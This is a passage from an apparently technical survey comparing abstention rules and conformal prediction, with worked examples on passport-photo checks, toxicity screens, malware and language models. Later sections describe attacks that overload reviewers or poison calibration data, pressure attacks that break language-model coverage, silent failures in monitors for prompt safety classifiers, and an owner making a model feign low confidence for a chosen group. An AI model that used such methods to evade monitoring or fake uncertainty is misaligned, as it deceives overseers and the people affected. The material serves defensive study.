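Any sensible rule makes fewer errors if it abstains more often, so a fair comparison needs similar workloads. The cost benchmark by Singh and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because its main comparison is with a classifier that never abstains.

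### Seven rules for passport photographs

Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova ran the most direct comparison for two-class decisions. They started with BioGaze, an open-source program that checks passport photographs against official requirements. For each of 14 requirements, they trained a logistic model to predict a violation from BioGaze's 14 pass/fail decisions and seven other outputs, such as head angles and eye openness.

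The photographs came from TONO, a collection showing 275 artificial people. Most appear in photos of several violations, so splitting the images at random would have put the same faces in both calibration and test data. The researchers therefore split by person, with 165 people for training, 55 for calibration and 55 for testing, and averaged the results over five such splits.

Commit or Abstain set the thresholds for Chow's rule so that about 10% of calibration decisions went to a retake. The two-threshold rule was tuned to send about the same share while minimising a penalty of 10 per missed violation and 1 per false alarm. The conformal rules had a 90% coverage target. One of them, randomised adaptive sets, adds up class probabilities from the most likely label down and uses a random draw to decide whether to include borderline labels.

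| Strategy | Retakes | False-positive rate | Committed error rate | Violations flagged | Violations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioGaze alone | 0% | 14.5% | 13.8% | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| Logistic models, no abstention | 0% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Chow's rule | 9.6% | 2.7% | 3.1% | 80.0% | 3.9% |
| Tuned two-threshold rule | 7.3% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 79.8% | 4.8% |
| Pooled conformal | 7.4% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 80.8% | 4.9% |
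| Class-conditional conformal | 10.4% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 87.8% | 3.9% |
| Randomised adaptive sets | 7.2% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 89.0% | 3.8% |

All the percentages refer to decisions about single requirements, and each photo is checked against 14 requirements. The false-positive rate is the share of all compliant cases that a rule flags as violations. For the rules that abstain, the last two columns don't add up to 100% because some violations go to a retake. Each of these five rules flags between 94% and 96% of the violations it decides on.

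The largest improvement comes from the logistic models, which cut BioGaze's false-positive rate from 14.5% to 4.8% without abstaining. Class-conditional sets lower it only a little further, to 3.9%, and require retakes on a tenth of decisions.

Chow's rule accepts the same share of violations as the class-conditional rule, with fewer false positives and slightly fewer retakes. The class-conditional rule flags more violations outright, while Chow's rule sends twice as many to a retake. This difference matters less for passport photos than elsewhere because the person has to take another picture either way, although after a rejection they know which requirement to fix.

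The tuned two-threshold rule has the lowest false-positive rate but accepts slightly more violations. Each photo violates one requirement out of 14, so only about 71 of every 1,000 decisions concern a violation. The tuned rule therefore accepts less than one more violation per 1,000 decisions than class-conditional sets do, while avoiding about 22 false positives and 31 retakes. A missed violation would have to be at least 35 times as bad as a false positive for class-conditional sets to be the better choice. The difference in accepted violations is smaller than the variation between splits.

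Randomised adaptive sets do better than the other conformal rules. They need fewer retakes than Chow's rule at about the same false-positive rate, so conformal methods don't always do worse than a plain threshold. Only the tuned two-threshold rule does better than randomised adaptive sets here, with fewer false positives at nearly the same workload.

### Why the usual target did worse

Class imbalance and the way the logistic models were trained explain much of the gap. Violations and compliant cases had equal total weight in training, although compliant cases are 13 times as common. The models' scores therefore overstate the probability of a violation, and a band centred on 0.5 flags too many compliant photos. The tuned rule can correct this by raising its upper cutoff. The class-conditional rule could too, but, as on SR-MMP, it used the same target error rate for both classes, which allowed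 many more mistakes on the more common class.

Some requirements are also much easier to check than others. Under pooled calibration with a 90% target, the easiest requirements get many empty sets, so people retake photos that the models would almost always have judged correctly. Chow's rule matched the 3.5% false-positive rate of pooled conformal sets with retakes on 4.9% of decisions instead of 7.4%.

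When Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova varied α, the class-conditional rule always required retakes on at least about 10% of decisions. A likely reason is that each requirement has its own α at which retakes are rarest, so one shared α can't suit all 14. At α = 0.10, 6% of the sets were empty and 4% were doublets. An authority that can allow retakes on only 5% of decisions could therefore use Chow's rule, but couldn't meet that limit by changing the shared α.

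At every abstention rate in the sweep that both kinds of rule reached, the tuned rules' false-positive rate among decided cases was no higher than the conformal rules'. This was despite fairly crude tuning. In 27 of 70 fits, no pair of thresholds gave a retake rate close enough to the desired one, so the two-threshold rule fell back on a fixed band from 0.4 to 0.6.

### Control over missed violations

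Users cannot set a target for violations in advance with either the tuned rules or the pooled conformal rule. On the requirement that a photo must not be posterized (reduced to a few flat colour tones), the pooled rule's sets covered only 37% of violations on average over ten splits, although overall coverage was about 90%. Its average coverage of violations was below 90% for 11 of the 14 requirements. Class-conditional calibration gave averages between 89% and 92% for every requirement.

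The rule can accept few bad photos even when coverage is low. In the five splits used for the comparison, pooled sets missed the true label for about 18% of violations. Only 4.9% of violations got a wrong singleton and were accepted, while the other 13% or so got an empty set and went to a retake. Class-conditional calibration reduced the misses to 10%, but reduced the accepted violations only to 3.9%. These figures are averages, so the rule could still accept a much larger share of violations for a particular requirement, such as posterization.

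For each requirement, the class-conditional guarantee limits the probability of accepting a violation to 10%, averaged over possible calibration samples. An authority that calibrates only once may accept more than 10% of violations. For posterization, coverage in single splits ranged from 77% to 98%. For frontal pose, which had only about 12 calibration violations, it ranged from 60% to 100%.

A tuned rule can also get a guarantee if the authority tests it on separate labelled photos. If the rule accepts none of 29 independent violations, the binomial formula from the previous section gives 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than 10% of violations. Testing all 14 requirements this way would take at least 29 violations per requirement, or 406 in total, while class-conditional calibration can work with as few as nine per requirement. In return, the test's guarantee holds with high probability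 rather than on average.

Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova recommend a tuned rule for an organisation that has a budget for retakes and wants the best measured performance. For an organisation that must document its miss rate in advance, they recommend class-conditional sets. They report that guaranteeing the miss rate this way raises the false-positive rate by one to three percentage points.

### Fourteen decisions about one photo

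Coverage of 90% for each requirement doesn't give 90% coverage for the whole photo. If the misses were independent, all 14 sets would contain their true labels with probability 0.9¹⁴, or 23%. The measured figure was 27%.

A Bonferroni correction, which here divides α by 14, raised the target for each requirement to 99.3% and joint coverage to 91%. Photos with at least one doublet or empty set counted as retakes, which meant 96% of photos with pooled calibration and all of them with class-conditional calibration. At the stricter target, class-conditional calibration needs at least 139 calibration violations per requirement. Even the most common violation appeared only 93 to 143 times in the calibration data, depending on the split, so almost every set included "violation".

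An authority that mainly wants to keep bad photos out doesn't need this correction. The rule accepts a photo only if all 14 sets are {compliant}, so a photo with a violation can be accepted only if the set for the violated requirement misses the true label. Class-conditional calibration already limits that probability to 10%.

By contrast, a single false positive is enough to reject a good photo. If errors were independent and as frequent as in the table, class-conditional sets would reject 43% of good photos, Chow's rule 32% and the tuned two-threshold rule 19%. Errors on the same photo are probably correlated, which would lower all three figures, but a difference of two percentage points per requirement can still become a large difference per photo.

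The researchers also tried the complete decision rule on 925 photos with a violation, using class-conditional sets. It rejected 88.3% for the correct reason, sent 5.5% to a retake and rejected 6.2% only for a requirement the photo met. Someone whose photo was in that last group would fix the wrong thing and probably be rejected again. The rule accepted none of the 925, but this isn't evidence of safety because it didn't accept any other photo in the test either.

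TONO can't properly test acceptance because it contains no photos that meet every official requirement. Its design also makes the task easier than at a passport office. Every photo violates exactly one of the 14 requirements, so a sign of one violation is evidence that the other 13 are met. When the logistic models could use only BioGaze's decision on the requirement in question and the seven other outputs, their false-positive rate rose from 4.8% to 10.7%. Without any of the pass/fail decisions, it was 40%.

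Class-conditional coverage stayed at 90% or above in these tests, but the share of doublets rose from 4% to 10% and then to 55%. The tests with weaker inputs didn't include the tuned rules, so the tuned rules' advantage might be larger or smaller on real photographs. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova propose repeating the study on DFIC, which contains 58,633 images of 1,016 real people, including compliant photos.

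### Image classifiers with many classes

With more than two classes, a conformal rule and a plain threshold can rank cases differently, so one could outperform the other. In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) compared such rankings on photo datasets with about 100 to 1,000 classes. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates from zero to 90%, which compares the methods at the same workloads.

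| Images | Ranked by largest probability | Ranked by set size, best of three α | Ranked by set size over all α |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.3% | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.7% | 96.0% | 97.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 85.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 86.9% | 87.1% | 88.1% |

The plain probability beat set size on three of the four collections, and the difference on ImageNetV2 is too small to matter. Set size loses information because many images share the same size. On Caltech-101, the accuracy averaged 96.0% at α = 0.01 but only 91.4% at α = 0.10. The classifier is so accurate there that, at the looser setting, nearly every image gets a set with one label, and set size can't show which of them to reject first. (The researchers filled empty sets with the most plausible label.)

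The last column ranks by the logarithm of the set size, averaged over all values of α, so it uses much more information than a single set. This ranking beats ranking by the largest probability by about one percentage point on Caltech-101 and ImageNetV2. On Caltech-101, ranking by the *second*-largest probability does nearly as well, at 97.7%, so most of the gain there doesn't require conformal prediction. On ImageNetV2, ranking by the second-largest probability reaches only 86.2%, so the conformal ranking has a clearer advantage.

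That advantage depends on the nonconformity score, which is 1 − p(y|x) in the table. With three other common scores, Chau and colleagues found that ranking by the largest probability beat all five of their conformal rankings in all seven combinations of images and model.

### Language models

Wang and colleagues had three language models debate ten-option questions, then looked at the 586 cases in which the models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. At a 95% target, a rule that commits only when the prediction set contains exactly one label would have sent 81.9% of these cases to a person. Simple thresholds on the largest probability, or on how widely the probability was spread over the options, would have sent a comparable share.

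The paper also reports accuracy up to 22.1 percentage points higher than with a rule that acts as soon as the models agree. The workloads differ, though, because the agreement rule never asks a person. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to selecting easier questions. In their view, the benefits of the conformal version are its coverage guarantee and the short list of options it gives the reviewer. The guarantee applies to a round of debate chosen in advance, but not to their policy of acting at the first singleton, which produced the higher accuracy.

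Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*, used reinforcement learning to choose two error levels. One sets the cutoff for giving a single answer, and the other sets the cutoff for abstaining. Between the two cutoffs, the system returns a set of answers. On ten multiple-choice datasets with questions about texts and images, they report better results than with two standard conformal methods. For the language model Yi-34B, for example, accuracy averaged over rejection rates rose from 0.846 with the usual score to 0.970.

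This result doesn't favour conformal sets over plain thresholds. The learned policy chooses its action from the model's largest probability, with some randomness near the cutoffs, so it is a confidence threshold rule. The main results don't compare it with an ordinary tuned threshold, so they don't show whether the learning helps. Training also measures reward on the test questions, so part of the gain may come from fitting them. Tayebati and colleagues warn that a learned policy may overfit or distort the conformal guarantee.

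Testing thresholds on held-out cases can justify a looser cutoff than a user would otherwise risk. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) examines administrative texts labelled by AI systems and weights each text by the dollars attached to it. With a 5% error target, a naive rule that accepted every label with at least 95% confidence accepted 71% of the dollars, with an error rate of 0.5%. The *Learn then Test* procedure from the previous section chose a cutoff of about 92% and accepted 80% of the dollars, with an error rate of 0.6%. A third rule, which selected texts by conformal p-values, accepted nothing at this target because, with only 53 comparison cases, even the best text couldn't get a small enough p-value.

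A better confidence score may help more than a better cutoff. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of deciding whether to release short factual answers from the model Qwen3-14B. The first asked the model whether its answer was true and calibrated the model's response on 500 questions. The second trained a separate selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong. Both released an answer if its estimated probability of being correct exceeded a threshold. The researchers combined the results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

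On trivia questions, the selector raised the share answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. The committed error mass stayed at about 4.5% of all questions, so users got about 50% more answers with no more mistakes. A new cutoff on the old score would not be expected to do this, because a cutoff can't change which answers the score ranks highest. Rabanser makes the same point about calibration, which can correct the probabilities but can't by itself fix a bad ranking.

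Terven and colleagues also applied the selector, without recalibrating it, to a second collection of questions, NQ-Open. It again did better than using the model's own confidence, but it made so many mistakes that never answering would have scored higher under their penalty for wrong answers.

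## Does the trade-off hold once the rule is in use?

A laboratory usually calibrates once and keeps the same thresholds for months, so its errors and workload partly depend on which calibration sample it happened to draw. They can also change if the incoming molecules change or if someone tampers with the inputs or the calibration data.

### The luck of one calibration

With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, the calibrated rule's true coverage is below 90% in 45% of calibrations. The guarantee still holds because it applies to the average coverage over calibration samples.

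Replacing each calibration score with the share of future true-label scores below it shows where the 45% comes from. If scores are continuous, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the model. The rule's threshold is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, so its coverage is the k-th smallest of the n shares, which follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution.

For n = 100 and a 90% target, k is 91. Coverage is below 90% if at least 91 of the 100 calibration scores come from the lowest 90% of all scores. The expected number is 90, and the binomial probability of getting 91 or more is 45.1%.

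More calibration data makes the shortfalls smaller but not rarer. With 500 cases, coverage is still too low in 47.8% of calibrations, but its standard deviation falls from 3.0 to 1.3 percentage points. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of the usual guarantee because a hospital with an unlucky calibration sample may get poor coverage. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows the same spread for prediction intervals and proposes a stricter threshold.

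### Zwart's correction

Zwart's Small-Sample Beta Correction lets the user choose how often a calibration may fall short. The inputs are α and an accepted risk δ.

1. For each u from 1 to n, consider the u-th *largest* calibration score as the threshold. The most cautious choice is u = 1.
2. Compute the probability that a Beta(n+1−u, u) variable is at least 1 − α. This is the chance that the threshold gives enough coverage.
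3. Use the largest u for which this probability is at least 1 − δ. If there is none, report that the request is infeasible.

With n = 100 and α = δ = 0.10, the probability that coverage is at least 90% is 94.2% for u = 6 and 88.3% for u = 7. The laboratory needs this probability to be at least 90%, so it uses the sixth-largest score, where the ordinary method would use the tenth-largest. In effect, it aims for 94.1% coverage so that it can rely on getting at least 90%.

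A request is infeasible if even the largest score is too risky a threshold. That threshold falls short when all n calibration scores come from the lowest 1 − α of scores, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The request is therefore feasible only if

α ≥ 1 − δ^(1/n).

For δ = 0.10, this requires 22 calibration cases for 90% coverage and 230 for 99%, compared with 9 and 99 for the ordinary guarantee.

Under class-conditional calibration, each class needs that many cases. Zwart's software, SSBC, accepts a separate α and δ for each class. If both classes have δ = 0.10, at least one will fall short of its target coverage in 19% of calibrations. With ten classes, this happens in up to 65%. To keep the overall risk at 10% with ten classes, a user could set δ = 0.01 for each, which raises the minimum for 90% coverage to 44 cases per class.

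A second version of the correction applies to coverage within a batch of future cases. A small batch can have low coverage even if the rule's true coverage is high enough, so this version needs a larger margin. For a batch of 100 and δ = 0.10, the laboratory would have to aim for about 93% coverage even with unlimited calibration data.

Zwart simulated a million runs, each with 100 calibration cases and 100 future cases. Coverage among the future cases was below 90% in 41% of runs without a correction, 9.6% with the new correction and 0.04% with an older one. The older correction, like the one that Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use, allows for the largest error anywhere in the distribution of scores, although only the error at the threshold matters. With 100 calibration cases, its safety margin is larger than α itself, so it uses the largest score as the threshold.

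The toxicity data show the price of each correction. These are averages over the twelve Tox21 assays, with 100 random splits of each and α = δ = 0.10:

| Calibration | Average coverage | Runs with too little coverage | Singletons | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 91.7% | 30.5% | 52% | 48% |
| Zwart's correction | 95.1% | 6.8% | 40% | 60% |
| Older correction | 98.6% | 0.5% | 22% | 78% |

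Zwart's correction adds 120 reviews per 1,000 molecules, and the older correction adds 300. Much of this increase comes from the rarer class, because the average calibration sample contained only 46 active compounds for one assay and no more than 235 for any. With 50 cases of a class, the batch version of the correction uses the second-largest score, which is equivalent to a target of 96%.

### Auditing workload and errors

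No formula of this kind exists for workload or committed errors. Coverage depends only on how the true label's score ranks among the calibration scores, but whether the rule commits also depends on the other label's score. As the example from Mehrtens and colleagues showed, two classifiers can both have 90% coverage while one abstains on 10% of cases and the other on 90%.

The laboratory can't measure these quantities reliably on its calibration cases either. With n = 100 and k = 91, exactly 91 calibration scores are at or below the threshold, so coverage on those cases is 91% whatever the true coverage is. Workload and error counts on those cases are also affected, because the same cases were used to choose the threshold.

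Zwart's estimates from the calibration data, as used in the solubility screen, are only for planning. On the NR-AR assay, the estimate was 88 committed errors per 1,000 compounds, while the rate on the audit split was 61.

An audit split avoids the problem because the rule is already fixed when the laboratory counts the results. The number of audited cases with a given outcome then follows a binomial distribution, which gives an exact confidence interval for the true rate. The intervals below are for audit splits of 1,000 molecules with the same proportions as the two assays.

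| Quantity | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-MMP, committed error mass | 81 of 1,000 | 8.1% | 6.5% to 10.0% |
| SR-MMP, committed error rate | 81 of 768 | 10.5% | 8.5% to 12.9% |
| NR-AR, active compounds labelled "inactive" | 1 of 74 | 1.4% | 0.03% to 7.3% |

The last row shows that the true error rate among the "inactive" labels could be five times the measured rate, so an audit can establish little about a rare outcome.

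These intervals are for long-run rates. The committed error mass in a single batch varies by chance, so for the next 1,000 molecules it could easily be anywhere from about 6% to 11%. Workload is easier to track because counting singletons doesn't require labels.

The intervals are valid only if the laboratory chose the rule and the quantity before it looked at the audit results. Otherwise luck affects the choice, as in the threshold searches described earlier. Suppose the laboratory audits 50 settings, each of which commits on 400 molecules and has a true error rate of 10%. If their results were independent, the setting with the fewest errors would make about 27, or 6.8%, and its interval of 4.5% to 9.7% would exclude the true rate.

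The problem returns if a user keeps comparing several rules while they are in operation. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, explain why it is a mistake to discard the rules with proven undercoverage and then pick the remaining rule with the smallest sets. A rule with slightly too little coverage can survive the first step because there isn't enough evidence against it yet, and it is then likely to be picked because low coverage makes sets smaller.

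Their alternative is to compute confidence intervals that hold for all the rules and at all times together. Suppose the user tolerates a miss rate of 10% and wants the lowest workload:

| Rule | Workload | Interval for the miss rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 11% to 16% | Ruled out |
| B | 20% | 8% to 13% | Possible |
| C | 30% | 6% to 9.5% | Certified |
| D | 40% | 3% to 6% | Certified |

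Rule C has the lowest workload of the certified rules, so D can't be the best choice. B might be, if its miss rate turns out to be low enough, so the method keeps both B and C. The user can check again after every new label without invalidating the result.

Li and Zhu's intervals don't require exchangeability, but they require the true label of every case. They are also for the average miss rate since monitoring began, so a recent rise can go unnoticed. A rule that missed 5% of labels for nine months and 30% in the tenth averages 7.5%, still within the limit.

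### When fewer molecules are toxic

An audit describes the stream from which its cases came. Suppose that, after the SR-MMP audit, the laboratory moves to a library with half as many toxic molecules, while the classifier treats each class exactly as before. The numbers per 1,000 molecules become:

| | Original library | New library |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic molecules | 148 | 74 |
| "Toxic" labels | 176 | 129 |
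| Wrong "toxic" labels | 70 (40%) | 76 (59%) |
| "Non-toxic" labels | 592 | 637 |
| Wrong "non-toxic" labels | 11 (1.9%) | 6 (0.9%) |
| Doublets | 232 | 234 |
| All committed errors | 81 | 82 |

Coverage within each class is unchanged, as class-conditional calibration guarantees. Overall coverage, workload and the total number of errors are nearly unchanged. But a "toxic" label, which used to be right more than half the time, is now wrong 59% of the time. In the earlier cost analysis, committing to that label made sense if a review cost at least 0.40 times as much as a false alarm, and that minimum has now risen to 0.59.

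The laboratory could notice that "toxic" labels have dropped from 176 to 129. If it knew that the classifier still treated each class as before, it could work out the new share of toxic molecules, π, from the original table. The rule labels 71.6% of toxic molecules and 8.2% of non-toxic ones "toxic", so

0.716π + 0.082(1 − π) = 0.129,

which gives π = 7.4%. With more than two classes, the user would solve one such equation for each type of prediction set.

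However, the count would also drop to 129 if the share of toxic molecules stayed the same and the classifier began to label 47 more of them "non-toxic". The numbers of "non-toxic" labels (639) and doublets (232) would be almost the same as in the new library, but the rule would miss 58 toxic molecules instead of 6. Counting prediction sets therefore doesn't distinguish a safer library from a failing classifier, but testing 100 random molecules labeled "non-toxic" probably would. About one would be toxic in the safer library, and about nine with the failing classifier.

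### Rejecting unfamiliar malware

Malware detection is a severe test of a fixed rule because malware developers keep changing their programs. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes one of the first conformal responses, the Transcend framework that Jordaney and colleagues introduced in 2017. Transcend relies on a Conformal Evaluator, which uses nonconformity scores from the classifier under examination to judge the quality of its predictions, according to *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026). If a new program fits its predicted class worse than almost all earlier members of that class, Transcend withholds the prediction.

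Barbero and colleagues extended the idea in 2022 with Transcendent. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) still cites both systems as the basis for rejecting uncertain predictions under drift.

A poor conformal score, like an empty set, is an unreliable sign of novelty. New malware that resembles harmless software gets an ordinary score for "harmless", so the system accepts it as harmless.

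A more recent system, *DRMD* (2025), uses reinforcement learning to choose between classifying a program and rejecting it. Its evaluation covers 172 settings and measures performance over time. DRMD scored an average of 14.5 points higher than the baselines with rejection and 5.2 points higher without it. The gains with rejection varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.9 points, and in one setting without rejection DRMD scored 3.7 points lower than the best baseline.

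### Detecting a change without labels

True labels often arrive late or never, so many monitoring methods track the model's scores instead. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026), Liu, Prinster and Orabona treat this as a series of bets. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each new case, bets on whether the case's score will rank high or low within a fixed reference sample. If nothing has changed, no bet makes a profit on average, and wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the monitor runs. The user can therefore sound an alarm at 20.

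Because the reference sample is finite, ranks within it are slightly inaccurate, and the monitor could profit from this even without a shift. Each bet therefore pays a penalty. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence in the reference sample, the simplest formula for the penalty is

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2,000) = 0.043.

The bets become profitable only if the average rank moves from 0.5 to above 0.543 or below 0.457. If every score after a shift ranked at 0.7, the largest allowed bet would multiply wealth by 1.29 per case, and the alarm would sound after 12 cases.

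An earlier version of this monitor lost wealth on small bets before a shift and needed to regain it afterward. Its median detection delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 unchanged cases. Liu and colleagues set aside part of the initial wealth for a new series of bets at each possible starting time. On simulated data and corrupted photographs, their monitor detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier monitors after 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged cases. They prove that some growth in the delay, proportional to the logarithm of the time before the shift, is unavoidable.

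Even this monitor could miss the change in the toxicity screen. Zwart's models rank a random toxic molecule above a random non-toxic one in 80–85% of pairs. At 85%, halving the share of toxic molecules lowers the average rank of p(toxic) by only 0.074 × 0.35, or 0.026. This is less than the 0.043 penalty, so wealth would not grow systematically. The laboratory would need at least about 2,750 reference scores, or a tighter penalty formula, to detect the change.

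Testing a few molecules would reveal it sooner. If the laboratory tested 50 molecules labelled "toxic", it should find about 30 wrong labels in the new library, compared with 20 in the original. Such a sample from the original library would contain 30 or more wrong labels only about one time in 300.

### Recalibrating after an alarm

After an alarm, the laboratory can collect new labels and recalibrate. With toxic molecules at 7.4% of the stream, it would have to test about 300 molecules to find the 22 toxic ones that Zwart's correction requires for 90% coverage.

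Weighting the old calibration cases to match the new stream needs no new labels, but the weights have to be accurate. They usually come from a second model trained to distinguish old cases from new ones.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this approach on four classifiers that screen prompts to language models for harmful content. The system commits only when the prediction set contains a single label. A monitor compares the most recent scores with a reference sample and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much. It detected 86.8% of the shifts, counting only runs in which it raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 prompts, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

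The test shifts were large, though, from benign reference prompts to mostly harmful new ones, so the results don't show how well the monitor would detect a gradual loss of accuracy. False alarms were 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic like a real service's, unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic.

The reweighting failed for three of the four classifiers without any visible error. Each prompt was represented by a long list of numbers from inside the classifier, and with so many dimensions the second model could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It therefore scored every old prompt as unlike the new stream, and every calibration case got the same minimum weight, which left the old calibration essentially unchanged. Reducing the representation to 32 dimensions raised coverage by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 for another, but Leong measured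 this for only one of the five types of shift. A user can check for this failure by seeing whether the weights differ.

*WATCH* (2025) combines the two steps in one procedure, which adapts to changes in the features while it tests for a shift.

### Changing the inputs

An attacker who can alter the inputs may want the rule to commit to a wrong label, for example so that a harmful program passes as harmless. The attacker may instead want to cause abstentions and overload the reviewers. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) formalises this second aim as making the prediction sets as large as possible. A small attack may be enough to overload the reviewers. In the earlier staffing example, turning nine singletons a day into doublets would make the four chemists' queue grow without limit.

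Average coverage can hide an attack on selected cases. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines language models under pressure from unanimous wrong answers. When attackers chose 10% of the questions without knowing the correct answers, coverage on those questions fell by 36 to 40 percentage points, compared with 14 points when the questions were chosen at random. Overall coverage changed by at most four points, which a user could easily mistake for chance variation from a single calibration.

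Robust conformal prediction protects coverage against any change to the input up to a fixed size. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, present a simple version:

1. Add random noise once to every calibration input and compute the scores.
2. Calibrate at a stricter coverage target.
3. Add fresh noise to each new input before building its prediction set.

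The noise makes it harder for a small change to have a large, predictable effect on the score. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the attacker can move an input by a distance of at most r, a target of 1 − α′ guarantees coverage of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α′) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The user sets α′ so that this is at least 1 − α.

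The uniform model from the earlier sections gives an idea of the cost. To keep 90% coverage under attack, the laboratory would need:

| Largest change, r/σ | Coverage target | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 90% | 36.8% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 61.3% |
| 1 | 98.9% | 78.8% |

The workload would probably be higher in practice because noise also makes the model less certain. More noise lowers r/σ, so the user has to balance a less accurate model against a less strict target.

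Earlier methods average the model's output over many noisy copies of each input. The method in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) needs at least 70 to 110 copies to get sets about the same size as those Zargarbashi and colleagues get with one. Using one copy lets a user with a fixed computing budget run a larger and more accurate model. Their guarantee holds on average over the random noise, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it.

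With the commit-on-singletons rule, robust coverage limits wrong commitments to a share α of all cases, even if the attacker changes every input, but it doesn't limit abstentions. The attacker can rarely force the true label out of the set but can still add other labels, and the stricter target has already made doublets more common. Robust sets could therefore be worse for a user who mainly worries about overloading the review team.

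*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) offers an option for users who can't take on the extra reviews that larger sets would bring. It keeps the ordinary sets and computes how far their coverage could fall, for every size of attack at once.

### Poisoning the calibration data

An attacker who can add calibration records can increase the workload more easily than the number of errors. In the first worked example, 19 scores gave a threshold of 0.62 at a 90% target. Adding one record with a score of 0.99 raises the threshold to 0.81. Molecule C, with a 30% probability of being toxic, then gets a doublet instead of the singleton {non-toxic}. If such records make up 10% of a large calibration set, they account for all the permitted misses, so the threshold rises above every genuine score and few cases get a singleton.

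Records with very low scores do much less damage. Each one moves the threshold down by only about a tenth of a rank, while a high-scoring record moves it up by about nine tenths. If 10% of the calibration records have scores near zero, coverage on genuine cases falls from 90% to 88.9%. (Deleting difficult records is more effective, since each deletion lowers the threshold by about nine tenths of a rank.)

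If a share ε of the calibration data is contaminated, the user can replace α with α(1 − ε), a correction that *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) cites from earlier work. With α = 0.10 and 10% contamination, the corrected value is 0.09, which raises the workload in the uniform model from 36.8% to 40%. The correction restores coverage but does not reduce the extra reviews that high-scoring records cause.

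Accidental labelling errors tend to have the second effect, because a wrong label usually gets a high nonconformity score. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) reports an experiment on Californian census data with artificial label errors. At a contamination level of 20%, ordinary sets had 93.1% coverage and an average of 1.54 labels. A method that corrects for the errors had 90.7% coverage and 1.47 labels. Robustness made the sets smaller in this case, but the method required information about how the errors arose, which the researchers had because they created the errors themselves.

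Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, aim to stop an attacker from adding or removing labels, without knowing what the attacker did. They split the calibration data into separate parts, build a prediction set from each, and keep the labels that appear in enough of the sets. They also split the training data, train a classifier on each part, and use the classifiers' votes as the score. One poisoned record can then affect only one part.

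With ten calibration parts and a 90% target, a label needs at least eight votes to be in the prediction set. An attacker would have to corrupt eight parts to add a label with no votes and three to remove a label with all ten, but only one to remove a label with exactly eight.

Splitting the data causes problems even without an attack. Each part needs at least nine cases for a 90% target, or nine per class under class-conditional calibration. The voting threshold also comes from a binomial formula that treats the ten votes as independent, but all ten sets are for the same molecule, and a molecule that is difficult for one tends to be difficult for the others. With nine cases per part and continuous scores, coverage on clean data works out to 85.5% instead of 90%. With 100 cases per part, it is about 88%. Scholten and Günnemann state a 90% guarantee and report that coverage held in their experiments,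 but a user with small parts should check it on separate data. Those data should come from a source the attacker can't reach, or the attacker could corrupt the check as well.

### Abstaining on purpose

The organisation that runs the model can also misuse abstention. Rabanser shows that a model's owner can make it report low confidence for a chosen group of cases while its accuracy stays high. A lender could use this to send applications from one group to slow manual review and blame the model's uncertainty.

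A calibration audit can expose the manipulation because the model is right about these cases much more often than its reported confidence implies. Rabanser combines the audit with a cryptographic proof that the audited model is the one in use. The auditor still needs enough labelled cases from the affected group, since the manipulation doesn't show up anywhere else.
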